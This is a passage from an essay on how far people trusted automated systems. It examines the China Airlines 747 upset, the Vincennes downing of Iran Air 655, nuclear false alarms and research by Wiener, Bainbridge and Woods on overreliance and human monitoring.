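The autopilot worked as its designers intended, but the crew reported no warning that it was nearing the limit of its control. Under the four-part test, a missing warning counts as misleading output if one was due, and here one clearly would have helped. The captain also had time to act and evidence that something was wrong. Apart from the airspeed, the earliest sign in the cockpit was the control wheel, which had been turning left for more than a minute before the right wing dropped. But pilots did not normally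 check the wheel when scanning the instruments, and he did not have his hands on it.

The fourth question is harder to answer. The voice recorder kept only the last 30 minutes, and the crew left it running until after landing, so it recorded over the emergency. In the first days, the Los Angeles Times' *Crew Account, Data in China Jet Plunge Differ* (1985) reported that investigators were struggling to reconcile the crew's memories with incomplete flight data. The flight data survived for the minutes before the captain disconnected the autopilot, but they cannot show his reasons. His own statement was mainly about airspeed. He may have trusted the autopilot to keep the wings level, or he may have been so focused on airspeed that he did not think about the wings.

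Some reliance on the autopilot was sensible. If the first officer had been flying by hand, the captain would have relied on him to keep the wings level while the captain dealt with the engine. But the first officer, unlike the autopilot, could have told the captain that the wheel was nearly at its limit.

Fatigue may deserve more weight than the NTSB gave it. It was 2:14 a.m. in Taipei, four or five hours after the captain's usual bedtime, and he had slept for about two hours during the flight. The NTSB rejected fatigue as a cause, partly because he was alert to the problem as it developed. It also noted that the first officer had had less time off duty and performed well. The first officer had warned the captain about both the airspeed and the bank. But people differ in how they cope with a lost night's sleep, so the first officer's good performance is weak evidence that fatigue didn't affect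 the captain.

The altitude of 41,000 feet also mattered, because with one engine out the 747's normal cruising altitude at that weight was 37,000 feet. *A 1985 B747 Incident*, a commentary published by the University of Bielefeld, identifies the main misjudgement as flying so high that the aircraft could not stay level without approaching a stall once an engine failed. On that view the crew needed to descend at once, whether a pilot or the autopilot was flying. The first officer asked for a lower altitude at 10:14:11, without declaring an emergency, and air traffic control told him to stand by. Clearance came at 10:15:01, when the aircraft was already falling. Waiting for clearance, which had nothing to do with trust in a computer, may have kept the aircraft at 41,000 feet for some of those 50 seconds.

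Retellings tend to omit these details. The NTSB wrote that the disoriented crew were "unable to believe" their attitude indicators, but a summary in issue 3.79 of the RISKS digest states that the captain refused to believe what he saw. The summary also calls the diagnosis of a flameout wrong, although the NTSB found that the engine did flame out about a minute and a half after it first lagged. Both changes make the captain look more at fault.

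### What can carry over to advice

Joachim Meyer, a researcher on warning systems, distinguished two ways of following a machine, and Alberdi and colleagues adopted the distinction. Compliance means acting because the machine gives a warning, and too much of it produces errors of commission. Reliance means taking no action because the machine indicates all is well, and too much of it produces errors of omission.

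The China Airlines captain's mistake counts as reliance. The aircraft stayed level for almost three minutes after the engine lagged, which reassured him as an "all clear" message might have. A doctor who takes the absence of a drug alert from HELP as approval is in a similar position. In both cases, the lack of a warning could mean either that nothing is wrong or that the machine has not reported a problem, and the user needs another source to know which.

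The NTSB pointed out that a pilot who has only been monitoring needs time to work out what the aircraft is doing before correcting it, and that the problem can grow in the meantime. A pharmacist who has stopped checking drug combinations would similarly be slower to resume if the program failed. The delay would be less serious than in a banking 747, because a prescription can usually wait a few minutes.

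The accidents provide much less evidence about compliance, because neither crew received a recommendation, weighed it against other evidence and chose to follow it. The accidents cannot show how a physician would respond to MYCIN's cholera advice, because the physician would have had time to think and a stated conclusion to disagree with.

### Judging a crew after the event

Knowing how a flight ended changes how people see its earlier stages. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this effect in 1975 by giving people accounts of unfamiliar historical events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas, with several possible outcomes. People who had been told that one outcome had happened rated it as more likely than people who had not been told, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts they considered relevant.

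Like Fischhoff's informed readers, an accident investigator already knows the outcome. For the China Airlines case, the NTSB built a computer animation of the flight, seen from 300 feet behind the aircraft and 50 feet above it. Anyone watching can see the right wing going down and the wheel turning the other way, a view the captain never had.

The NTSB concluded that the crew had more than enough time to prevent the upset, because over three minutes passed between the loss of thrust and the loss of control. But the captain had less warning from the attitude indicator, his main instrument for keeping the wings level. Until 10:13:58 it showed nothing alarming, only level wings or a very slight bank to the left, and the heading had changed by only about 4 degrees in almost three minutes. The captain disconnected the autopilot 52 seconds later, three minutes and 40 seconds after the first sign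 of trouble.

This doesn't clear him. He knew that the engine had failed and that the speed was falling, and his manual required him to use the rudder and take over. A standard written before the accident protects well against hindsight, since investigators can compare the pilot's actions with the manual rather than with what now seems obvious. The SAS finding about disregarded procedures has the same strength. A finding of "overreliance" does not, because no manual stated how many seconds of trust in an autopilot were too many.

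The NTSB could compare the flight with two earlier ones, on 15 and 18 February, when the same engine lost thrust at 41,000 and 43,000 feet and the crews restarted it at lower altitude. The NTSB took this as proof that a crew could handle the failure. However, the logbook entries cover only the engine and the repairs, not how long those crews left the autopilot on. If they also left it on for a minute or two, they took some of the same risk, and nobody called it overreliance because no accident followed.

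Accident counts do not measure how often crews relied too much on automation. *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, a later study, cites an NTSB review of 37 airline accidents, 84 percent of which involved inadequate monitoring or a failure to challenge a colleague's mistake. The Flight Safety Foundation, an industry body, found that poor interaction between crews and automatic flight systems was a cause in 20 percent of 76 approach and landing accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997, or about 15 cases. The NTSB review included only accidents already attributed to crews, and poor interaction can include choosing the wrong setting on a system that works correctly. Nobody had examined monitoring on a matching set of flights that landed safely.

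### Asking the pilots

Surveys include pilots who have not had an accident. In 1980, Earl Wiener, a psychologist at the University of Miami, and Renwick Curry questioned whether cockpit automation had already gone too far. Wiener then spent three years studying Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines. The 757 was one of the first airliners to replace most dials with computer screens. Wiener (1989) reported the results to NASA in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*.

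He asked the pilots about training, errors, workload and their general attitude to automation, and had them compare the 757 with aircraft they had flown before. They enjoyed flying the 757 but had mixed views on whether automation reduced workload and errors or made the flight easier to manage. More than half agreed that the automation still sometimes did things that surprised them. Pilots who cannot predict what a system will do next have good reason to watch it closely, though being surprised by a system is not the same as relying on it too much.

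In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener (1990) reported that many pilots were concerned that complacency might affect their performance. He wrote that the equipment was highly reliable and worked "as advertised". He thought the new cockpits needed less physical work and more planning and monitoring, and that they created opportunities for new and more serious errors. He also thought the findings probably applied to medicine and nuclear power, which was a reasonable guess, but a survey of pilots could not test it.

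The pilots' concern is evidence that people who used the equipment every day recognised the danger, but it does not show that they checked their instruments less. A pilot who worries about complacency may check more often as a result, while a complacent pilot may not worry at all. People can report deciding to stop checking, but they are much less likely to notice that they have gradually checked less over several years.

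Asking pilots the same questions over time can show whether their confidence grows with experience. In *Transition to Glass* (1999), Wiener described a later study that surveyed pilots on their first day of training for an advanced aircraft, after three or four months, and about a year after they began flying it. A survey of 1,268 pilots in the Asia-Pacific region, reprinted alongside it, covered many more people, but both surveys recorded what pilots thought they did.

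### Reports that pilots filed themselves

A third source is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976. Pilots and controllers describe incidents in their own words, and NASA removes their names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The reports therefore include mistakes that a pilot would hesitate to admit to an employer and many near misses that nobody would otherwise have investigated.

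The same protection biases which incidents get reported. A pilot who has flown through an assigned altitude and knows a controller saw it on radar has a strong reason to file a report, but one who noticed the autopilot drifting and corrected it has almost none. Like Neumann's collection, the reports therefore can't be used to calculate a rate.

ASRS analysts had a category for complacency from the start. They defined it as self-satisfaction that could lead a person to stop being vigilant, based on an unjustified assumption that the system was in a satisfactory state. An analyst had to infer most of these elements from a page of text, much as investigators had to infer the China Airlines captain's reasons.

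Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and Kimberly Korte examined ASRS reports in a 1994 study of crews and automation, before Mosier and Skitka tested pilots in simulators. They found that 77 percent of the incidents in which overreliance was suspected involved a probable failure of vigilance. The figure covers only suspected cases, so it does not measure how common overreliance was in all automation incidents or flights. It is also partly circular, because a missed instrument reading is one of the main reasons to suspect overreliance. Still, in the pilots' own accounts, the problem was more often a failure to watch the system than a considered decision to believe it.

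NASA also telephoned pilots to fill gaps in their reports. *Advanced Cockpit Technology In the Real World* (Orlady, 1991) describes how staff selected reports from pilots of five advanced aircraft types, including the Boeing 757 and 767, and asked those pilots a prepared set of questions about the technology. Staff kept the reports anonymous. Calling while the pilot still remembers the event is one of the few methods from this period that could answer the fourth question directly, because the caller can ask why the pilot did not check. However, the answer is still the pilot's own explanation, and may make the pilot's conduct seem better than it was.

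The three methods have different limitations, so they are useful together. The NTSB could establish the bank angle at 10:14:33, but not what the captain was thinking. Wiener's pilots could describe their worries without linking them to any particular mistake. The ASRS reports linked a mistake to the pilot's own explanation, but came only from people who chose to write. All three methods suggest that pilots sometimes monitored reliable automation too little.

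The agreement among these methods would be stronger evidence if they had been fully separate. The NTSB's report on the China Airlines accident cited laboratory research showing that people are poor monitors, and used it to help explain the captain's behaviour. Researchers have since cited the same accident as an example of the problem. Both uses are legitimate, but the accident and the theory now partly support each other.

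### The accidents that automation prevented

None of these sources counted the errors that automation caught. Supporters of the new aircraft argued that concentrating on a few accidents gave a false picture. Harry Orlady, a retired airline captain, held that automation could play an important part in improving safety if designers fitted it properly to its users. The NTSB made a similar assumption in its 1984 letter, which proposed better training and did not suggest removing the autothrottle.

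The best evidence at the time was the safety record. The Boeing 767 and 757 entered service in 1982 and 1983, and when Wiener published his survey in June 1989, no passenger had died in an accident involving either type. If automation had made crews dangerously complacent, six years of airline flying should have produced some sign of it. But both types were new, well maintained and fitted with better engines than older aircraft, so automation alone cannot explain their record. The Airbus A320, which was even more automated, had fatal crashes in 1988 and 1990, within two years of entering service.

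The ground proximity warning system provides a more direct argument, because it did give advice. It calculates when an aircraft is getting dangerously close to the ground and tells the crew to pull up. The United States required it on airliners in the mid-1970s, and crashes in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground became much rarer among American airlines. Other changes, such as better radar warnings for controllers, also contributed. Pilots who obeyed the alarm were trusting a computer over their own belief about where they were, and the computer was usually right when it mattered.

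Too little trust in automated warnings could be fatal. In November 1983 an Avianca Boeing 747 descended towards Madrid off its correct course, and its ground warning sounded seconds before it hit a hill. The crew did not respond to the warning as their instructions required, and investigators listed this among the causes. The crash killed 181 people, whereas everyone survived the two accidents in which the NTSB cited overreliance.

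## Military warnings and the shooting down of Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had about seven minutes to identify an aircraft approaching them over the Persian Gulf. They mistook it for an Iranian fighter and fired two missiles. The aircraft was Iran Air 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and all 290 people on board died.

The ship's computers had tracked Iran Air 655 as climbing, but the crew reported that it was an attacking aircraft on its way down. People nevertheless often cite the disaster as a case of misplaced trust in a computer.

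### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects radar, computers and missiles and can follow many targets at once. Aegis measured an aircraft's position, speed and height. It could not identify the type of aircraft, so the crew had to work that out from other clues.

General George Crist, head of US Central Command, which directed American forces in the region, appointed Rear Admiral William Fogarty of his staff to investigate. Fogarty's findings are in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He compared the operators' testimony with the ship's tapes of its radar data and many of their key presses. The tapes did not cover the consoles of the captain, Will Rogers, and his closest advisers.

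The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian airlines shared with the Iranian air force. At that moment the Vincennes was in a gun battle with small Iranian boats. Its crew had received warnings of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend and knew F-14 fighters had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. The table gives times in Greenwich time and distances in nautical miles.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did, reported or later recalled |
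|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft over the runway, 47 miles away at 900 feet | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet at 34 miles, with a code that airliners use | A military code and a "possible F-14" |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles | One officer suggests a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet at 20 miles, climbing | Some operators recall it starting to descend |
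| 06:54:00 | 12,370 feet at 12 miles, 380 knots | One operator recalls 7,800 feet, 445 knots and descending |
| 06:54:05 | Still climbing | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 13,500 feet at 8 miles | The first missile hits |

The identification error began with transponder codes, which aircraft send in reply to radar queries. The airliner sent 6760 in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. The petty officer in charge of identification saw a different code, 1100 in the military Mode II, on a small separate display. He knew from intelligence reports that Iranian F-14s used 1100, so he announced a possible F-14.

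That display picked up replies only from the area he had last selected. He had selected the airliner as it left the runway and did not update the setting for almost 90 seconds. The airliner flew on, but the display was still set to the area around Bandar Abbas, where a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried the signal to the ship. The main Aegis computers, which matched each code to a particular aircraft, never recorded a Mode II code from the airliner.

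A second petty officer, the tactical information coordinator, queried the aircraft again and got only the Mode III code, but he still became convinced it was an F-14. Several people also believed they had heard the ship's signals intelligence room report an F-14, but the operator there denied making such a report. When an officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

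The coordinator was also the main source of the reports that the aircraft was descending. The heights that reached Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. After that the coordinator called out a falling height, although the figure on his screen should have been rising. Fogarty suggested that he had either read out the distance, which was falling, and listeners took it for the height, or he had confused the two numbers himself. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress who expects an attack unconsciously makes the data fit it. Both explanations are plausible, but neither the tapes nor the testimony can confirm them.

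Rogers had 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time on the gunboats and a jammed gun. His superiors had agreed that he could fire at 20 miles if the aircraft ignored warnings, but he waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. The first report of a descent reached him only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire.

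### How far the crew trusted the computer

Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders feared for weeks that Aegis would be blamed, because it was hard to see how such a system could mistake an airliner for a fighter. In the first official account, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it had been climbing and inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Anyone who assumed that Crowe's figures came from Aegis would have concluded that the computer was wrong, but the ship's own message that day had reported a descent at 7,800 feet.

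Aegis showed the correct height, so the altitude error appears to fail the first question of the four-part test, whether the computer's output was wrong or misleading. But the layout made a mistake more likely. Rogers and his advisers watched large screens that could not display height, so they had to read it from a small panel of figures. Fogarty and Crowe both recommended finding a way to show height on the large screens.

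There is unusually direct testimony on the fourth question, whether someone followed the computer's advice because it came from a computer. Rogers's adviser on air defence passed on the reports of a descent without checking the panel in front of him. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning colleagues he had worked with and considered reliable. Crist, who reviewed Fogarty's findings, wrote that a quick look at the panel would have shown the height increasing. This part of the disaster was closer to disuse than to overreliance, because the crew did not use a correct reading. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information.

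The military code is a more likely case of overreliance. The small display was misleading, the petty officer could have reset it, and within about a minute his colleague had evidence against the code. But both men already expected F-14s, so it is unclear whether they believed the code because a machine displayed it or because it confirmed what they feared.

Some later analysts have suspected another fault in the computers. Aegis first gave the airliner the number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, was using for it. Three minutes later, a British ship's data link assigned 4474 to a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone on the Vincennes who still used 4474 would then have got that aircraft's figures. One operator called up 4474 for five seconds and would have seen a speed of 448 knots. Two others later remembered the airliner's speed as 445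 and 450 knots, but Aegis had shown about 380.

The match may be a coincidence. Fogarty found that the airliner did not share its number with another aircraft at the critical time, and concluded that no such mix-up had occurred. Several people remembered a height of 7,800 feet. A simpler explanation for this, at least for one supervisor, is that the airliner fell through that height about half a minute after the missile hit.

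The crew of the Sides, about 18 miles away, reached different conclusions. Two of them thought the aircraft was carrying pilgrims to Mecca and said they had told an officer, but he did not remember hearing it. Their captain, David Carlson, judged that it was no threat to his ship, based on how close it would pass, the lack of radar signals, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and past experience. He noted a height of 11,000 feet. But Carlson had an easier decision, because the Sides was not fighting gunboats and the airliner was not flying straight at it. In 1989 he wrote publicly that the Vincennes had been too aggressive, an explanation that has little to do with computers.

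Crist thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, since Rogers already knew that the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was flying towards him and had not answered repeated radio warnings. The pilot was probably not listening to the emergency frequency so soon after take-off. If Crowe was right, Rogers might have fired even with a correct reading of the aircraft's height.

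### The argument over an "expert system in the loop"

In September 1990, contributors to the RISKS Digest (1990) argued about the case under the title "Expert system in the loop". The title did not fit the case well. Aegis had stored rules that could label or flag aircraft automatically, but none of its alert rules were used during the attack. An operator applied the label "assumed enemy", following a written order about aircraft from Iran.

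Clifford Johnson opposed launch on warning, the policy of firing nuclear missiles as soon as sensors detect an attack, before any warhead lands. He argued that since the Pentagon had held no one responsible for the Vincennes disaster, the error must have been mechanical. He also argued that officers with just minutes to decide could only gamble on whether the computers, or their own readings of the consoles, were right.

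Steven Philipson told Johnson to read the investigation. Philipson wrote that it found one person had misread the aircraft's height and speed, and a senior officer had not checked the data himself. He argued that people take a risk whenever they trust a machine, even a car's speedometer, but that the risk is usually reasonable. He added that ships had fired on friendly aircraft long before they had computers, and that American fighter pilots in the Second World War kept well clear of all ships, including their own side's.

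Philipson was right about the human errors and about the history. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identified the senior officer as Lustig and reported that the investigation had faulted him for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. But nobody was formally punished. The newspaper's *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Navy planned no disciplinary action, and the defence secretary ordered Crist to withdraw an administrative censure, according to the US Department of Defense. Johnson was correct that the Pentagon had blamed no one, but that does not make the error mechanical. Henry Spencer made the same point in the digest, arguing that finding a decision reasonable does not mean that nobody made a mistake.

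Johnson's claim about gambling is too strong. Three or four minutes allowed more than a random guess, since the people on the Sides could give reasons for Carlson's judgement and the remark about a commercial flight. But Rogers had no time to examine the data himself and had to rely on others while he fought the gunboats. Fogarty wrote that naval weapons could "reach further and often react more quickly than sensors can evaluate". Gunners in 1944 could often see the aircraft they fired at, while Rogers fired at one about ten miles away that nobody on his ship had identified by sight. Philipson's history shows that such mistakes are older than computers, but computers and long-range missiles allowed the crew of the Vincennes to make this one at a much greater distance.

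Spencer agreed with Johnson that people need time and independent sources of information, but doubted that the Vincennes was entirely without them. He thought the case showed that people ignore conflicting evidence in a crisis. The record fits this explanation better than either of the other arguments. The crew had the second transponder query, the remark about a commercial flight and the rising altitude figures on their panels, but none of these changed the identification. "Ignore" is slightly unfair to Rogers, however, who let the aircraft come past the 20-mile mark because one piece of evidence was missing.

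Spencer also thought that training the crew to be more sceptical of "the computerized reports" might have prevented the disaster. Scepticism about the military code would certainly have helped, but the false reports of a descent were spoken, and the computer would have corrected them.

Spencer mostly blamed whoever decided to fly an airliner through a combat zone. Horn (1990), in *Re: Expert systems in combat*, similarly argued that international law requires civilians in a combat area to identify themselves. But the pilot was in his assigned corridor, and Iranian controllers had not told him of the fighting. The warnings addressed an "unidentified aircraft" in naval language. Horn accepted that they were unclear, and Fogarty agreed that a pilot could not easily tell which aircraft was being warned. Iran had sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989, so Horn was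 wrong that nobody had taken the matter to an international court.

### Alarms that people doubted

Johnson was more concerned about nuclear war, in which officers would have about as little time to decide as Rogers had. Computers had already given false warnings of nuclear attack, but no one had launched missiles in response.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. The US General Accounting Office concluded that test data had accidentally entered the live warning system. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, says the warning came from software that simulated an attack. Newspapers reported that a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the Archive calls a distortion.

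According to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, officials decided after six minutes that no immediate action was necessary, because satellites had not confirmed an attack. The satellites were good independent evidence, since they detected missiles directly and did not depend on the simulated data. In the National Security Archive's account, however, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning appeared that an attack was under way. Fighters took off. Some people therefore probably believed the display for a time, and others prevented anything worse by checking before they did something irreversible.

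A failed computer chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. On 3 June the number of incoming missiles on the screens went from 2 to 0 to 200, according to The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning June 3 1980*. No real attack would produce such figures, so people had reason to doubt the display. Staff at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, also telephoned NORAD and learned that its sensors had detected nothing, but the alert still lasted about 30 minutes.

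Engineers then changed the program to recognise the error if it happened again. According to an official account published by the National Security Archive, a similar error occurred on 6 June and the changed program did not identify it at once. Bomber crews went on alert and started their engines, but no bomber taxied or took off. Starting the engines did little harm and kept the crews ready while others checked the warning. Once the aircraft was close, Rogers had no comparable intermediate step except waiting.

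In the third case, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at the early-warning satellite command centre near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. The computers reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had misled the satellites' sensors.

Petrov later gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it, and the staff who watched its images could not see a missile. Ground radar showed nothing either, but it could detect missiles only some minutes after the satellites did, so it could confirm his judgement but not be the basis for it.

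Petrov's reasoning was sensible but could have been wrong. Soviet leaders also feared a small surprise attack on their command centres, and five missiles would have been consistent with one. Petrov told the *Washington Post* in 1999 that he had relied partly on "a funny feeling in my gut", and he put the odds of a real attack at about even. The details come largely from his own recollections years later, and hindsight may make his evidence look stronger than it was. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch.

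These alarms differ from the Vincennes case in what people expected. The officers in 1979 and 1980 were working in peacetime, and false alerts were common. Marshall Shulman of the State Department called them "not a rare occurrence" in a memo published in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. People who have seen many false alarms have good reason to look for a fault first. Rogers's crew were already under fire and had been told to expect an attack. Both groups judged new information partly by what they already believed, but only the officers who expected a false alarm were right.

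These three cases show that people can doubt a computer when the stakes are very high, but not how often they would doubt a false warning of nuclear attack. If a government had launched its missiles on a false alarm, there might have been no survivors to record it.

### Whether a program can allow for every circumstance

Defence secretary Harold Brown told President Carter after the 1980 alarms that false warnings were virtually inevitable, and that "human safeguards" would keep them under control. Henry Thompson, an artificial intelligence researcher at the University of Edinburgh, thought that such safeguards were essential and that no program could replace them.

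The title of Thompson's *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* refers to a false alarm on 5 October 1960. A radar station at Thule in Greenland warned of a missile attack, and a Canadian air marshal took 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the warning was false. The radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon, which its designers had not anticipated.

Thompson's argument has several steps:

1. A program acts on its specification, which describes the situations it may meet and what to do in each.
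2. In a complex setting, designers cannot describe every situation in advance.
3. Even faultless software on faultless hardware will therefore sometimes apply a rule where it does not belong. A billing program may send a customer a bill for £0.00, for example.
4. Designers of ordinary programs learn from such mistakes and correct them, but after a nuclear launch it would be too late.
5. Simulations cannot solve the problem, because whoever writes them leaves out the same situations.

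He concluded that nobody could ever build a reliable system for launching missiles automatically on warning, or a reliable automatic safety system for nuclear power stations. People had to be able to supervise these systems effectively, which was difficult in Europe, where both sides had placed missiles within eight minutes' flight of their targets.

The later false alarms support the second step. The moon caused a false radar alarm in 1960, and sunlight on clouds caused a false satellite alarm in 1983. The June 1980 repair also supports it. Engineers had changed the program specifically to recognise a repeat of the error, but it did not immediately identify a similar one three days later. The GAO expected better error checking to prevent a repeat of those two alarms, but false events were still occurring in 1985, according to its *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*. The chip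 is a weaker example because Thompson set hardware failures aside.

But a program may not need to list every cause of a false alarm. A rule to do nothing unless both satellites and radar detect missiles would have prevented a launch after the moonrise and after the sunlight, even if the programmers had foreseen neither. With invented figures of ten false alarms a year per network, each lasting ten minutes, alarms from the two networks would overlap about once in 260 years if they were independent.

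The 1979 alarm shows how that calculation can fail. The test data entered the computers that processed the warnings, so a rule inside those computers might have received false reports from both networks at once. Two sources are independent only if they share no equipment on the way to the person or computer that decides. Once in 260 years is also far too often if the result would be nuclear war. The objection therefore weakens Thompson's claim that a reliable system is impossible more than it weakens his fourth step, about having no second chance.

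Thompson also rejects a program too readily because it cannot be infallible, since people cannot foresee every situation either. The Vincennes had the human supervision he wanted, and the supervisors made the fatal mistakes while the computer had the airliner's correct altitude. Supervision helped in 1979 and 1980 because people had other evidence, enough time to obtain it, and no gun battle to distract them. Without those conditions, human supervision may add little protection.

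Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, share much of Thompson's concern. They note that rule-based systems have been used in nuclear operations for decades and often perform poorly in situations their designers did not expect. They also raise a danger that Thompson did not discuss, that automation bias could lead officers to surrender their judgement to the system in a crisis. But they argue that well-designed automation can process information faster, giving leaders more time to decide. On the Vincennes, a large screen showing the word "ascending" might have done that without letting the computer choose whether to fire.

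## Why people followed computers, and when it was reasonable

By the time the Vincennes fired on Iran Air 655, researchers had published several explanations of why people follow machines or stop checking them. Four describe different mechanisms and predict different mistakes, so they can help readers interpret case reports that give no reason for what someone did. These explanations do not show that following the computer was wrong. In 1989 three decision analysts calculated that a person may do better to follow an imperfect program every time than to judge each answer separately.

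### Errors that move

Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, argued that automating a task removes some human errors but allows others, because people still have to set the machine up, watch it and respond to its alarms. They therefore doubted that automation would eliminate human error, though engineers often hoped it would.

One of their examples was a Swift Aire Nord 262, a twin-propeller airliner that left Los Angeles in March 1979. A device on board detected any loss of engine power during the climb and feathered the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag. It was meant to stop crews from shutting down the wrong engine in an emergency. Soon after take-off, a broken hydraulic hose in the sensing mechanism triggered the device on the right engine, which had lost no power. This led the crew to shut down the left engine, the only one still driving the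 aircraft. The airliner came down in the Pacific, and people died.

In another incident, a crew in the southern hemisphere entered their starting position in the navigation computer as a northern latitude. Neither the crew nor the computer detected the mistake before take-off, and the aircraft had to turn back because nobody could reset the system in flight.

If Wiener and Curry were right, failures should cluster where people and machines hand work to each other. Several cases fit this pattern, including the double correction at Stoke-on-Trent and the steep descent that the Strasbourg crew probably entered by mistake. But a collection of failures cannot show whether automation reduced the total number of errors, and Wiener and Curry did not claim that automation had made flying more dangerous. They judged the ground proximity warning system very favourably despite its frequent false alarms.

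Wiener and Curry also thought that moderately reliable equipment might be the most dangerous kind. Operators expect unreliable equipment to fail and get used to dealing with it, and they seldom have to intervene when equipment is very reliable. Moderately reliable equipment seems highly reliable, so operators may be unable to handle a failure when it happens. The Boeing 747 already had 455 warnings and cautions, so designers wanted "smart" alarm software to suppress obvious false alarms and rank the rest. Wiener and Curry asked whether the software's logic would become too complex for pilots to check, leading them to rely on it too much.

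### What people lose by only watching

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why a person who only monitors a machine may be unable to take over from it. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) still uses "irony" in her sense, to mean a solution that makes a problem worse.

Bainbridge wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar processes. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent months watching an automatic controller may perform like a beginner. The expert also has to take over when something has gone wrong and the task is harder than usual.

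Operators' knowledge also fades, and some of it lasts only for a shift. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from a computer has to act without that preparation. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, as the autopilot did over the Pacific in 1985.

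Careful watching does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where little happens. Managers sometimes made operators keep a written log, but people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails.

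If this argument is right, takeovers should be slow or clumsy after long trouble-free periods, especially when staff have never done the job by hand. Wiener and Curry quoted a letter from an airline training manager that supports part of this. The manager wrote that good first officers who had spent only eight or nine months on the highly automated Lockheed L-1011 seemed inactive or complacent when they returned to the older Boeing 707. The airline doubled their training time on the route. Many pilots had apparently noticed the danger and regularly switched off the autopilot to stay in practice. Wiener and Curry knew of no accident that investigators had blamed on lost flying skill.

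Bainbridge's points about sudden takeovers matter less for a physician using an advisory program, who can usually spend a few minutes reading the chart. Her point about practice still applies, because a person who follows advice gets no practice working out the answer.

She also argued that human monitors face an "impossible task" if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than they do. They cannot repeat its reasoning in the time available, and if they disagree with it, they have no clear grounds for trusting their own judgement instead. This explains well why people defer to the computer, but "impossible" is too strong, because people can recognise an absurd result without being able to calculate the right one. At Hartford, for example, people did not need to repeat the analysis to see that the roof sagged twice as far as predicted.

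### Accept or reject

In 1985 David Woods, a researcher at the engineering company Westinghouse, applied similar reasoning to expert systems. In *Cognitive Technologies*, he described an imaginary consultation, much like a session with MYCIN, that ends with the user accepting or overriding the program's solution. He argued that this design uses the person mainly to collect data for the machine and filter out its bad answers.

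The user is responsible for the result but, in Woods's view, may have authority to override the machine only in principle. If the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious, the user may accept every answer. Another user may find reasons to call the program unreliable and reject all of its answers. Doctors who refer a patient to a human specialist usually avoid this problem because they hand over responsibility along with the decision.

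Filtering a computer's advice is also hard work. Woods quoted an account of a program for laying out integrated circuits that left five wires for the engineer to connect. The engineer did not know why the program had placed the other parts as it had, and had to rethink the whole problem. A user in this position may perform no better than the machine alone, and possibly worse.

Woods's account predicts all-or-nothing behaviour. Doctors at LDS Hospital followed HELP's advice about 80 percent of the time, which could still fit that prediction, because the average may combine many doctors who nearly always agreed with a few who seldom did. HELP also differed from the imaginary consultant by often commenting on orders that doctors had already chosen. Woods recommended this kind of help, in which a program warns of side effects or missing conditions and the user stays in charge of the problem.

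### Trust learned from results

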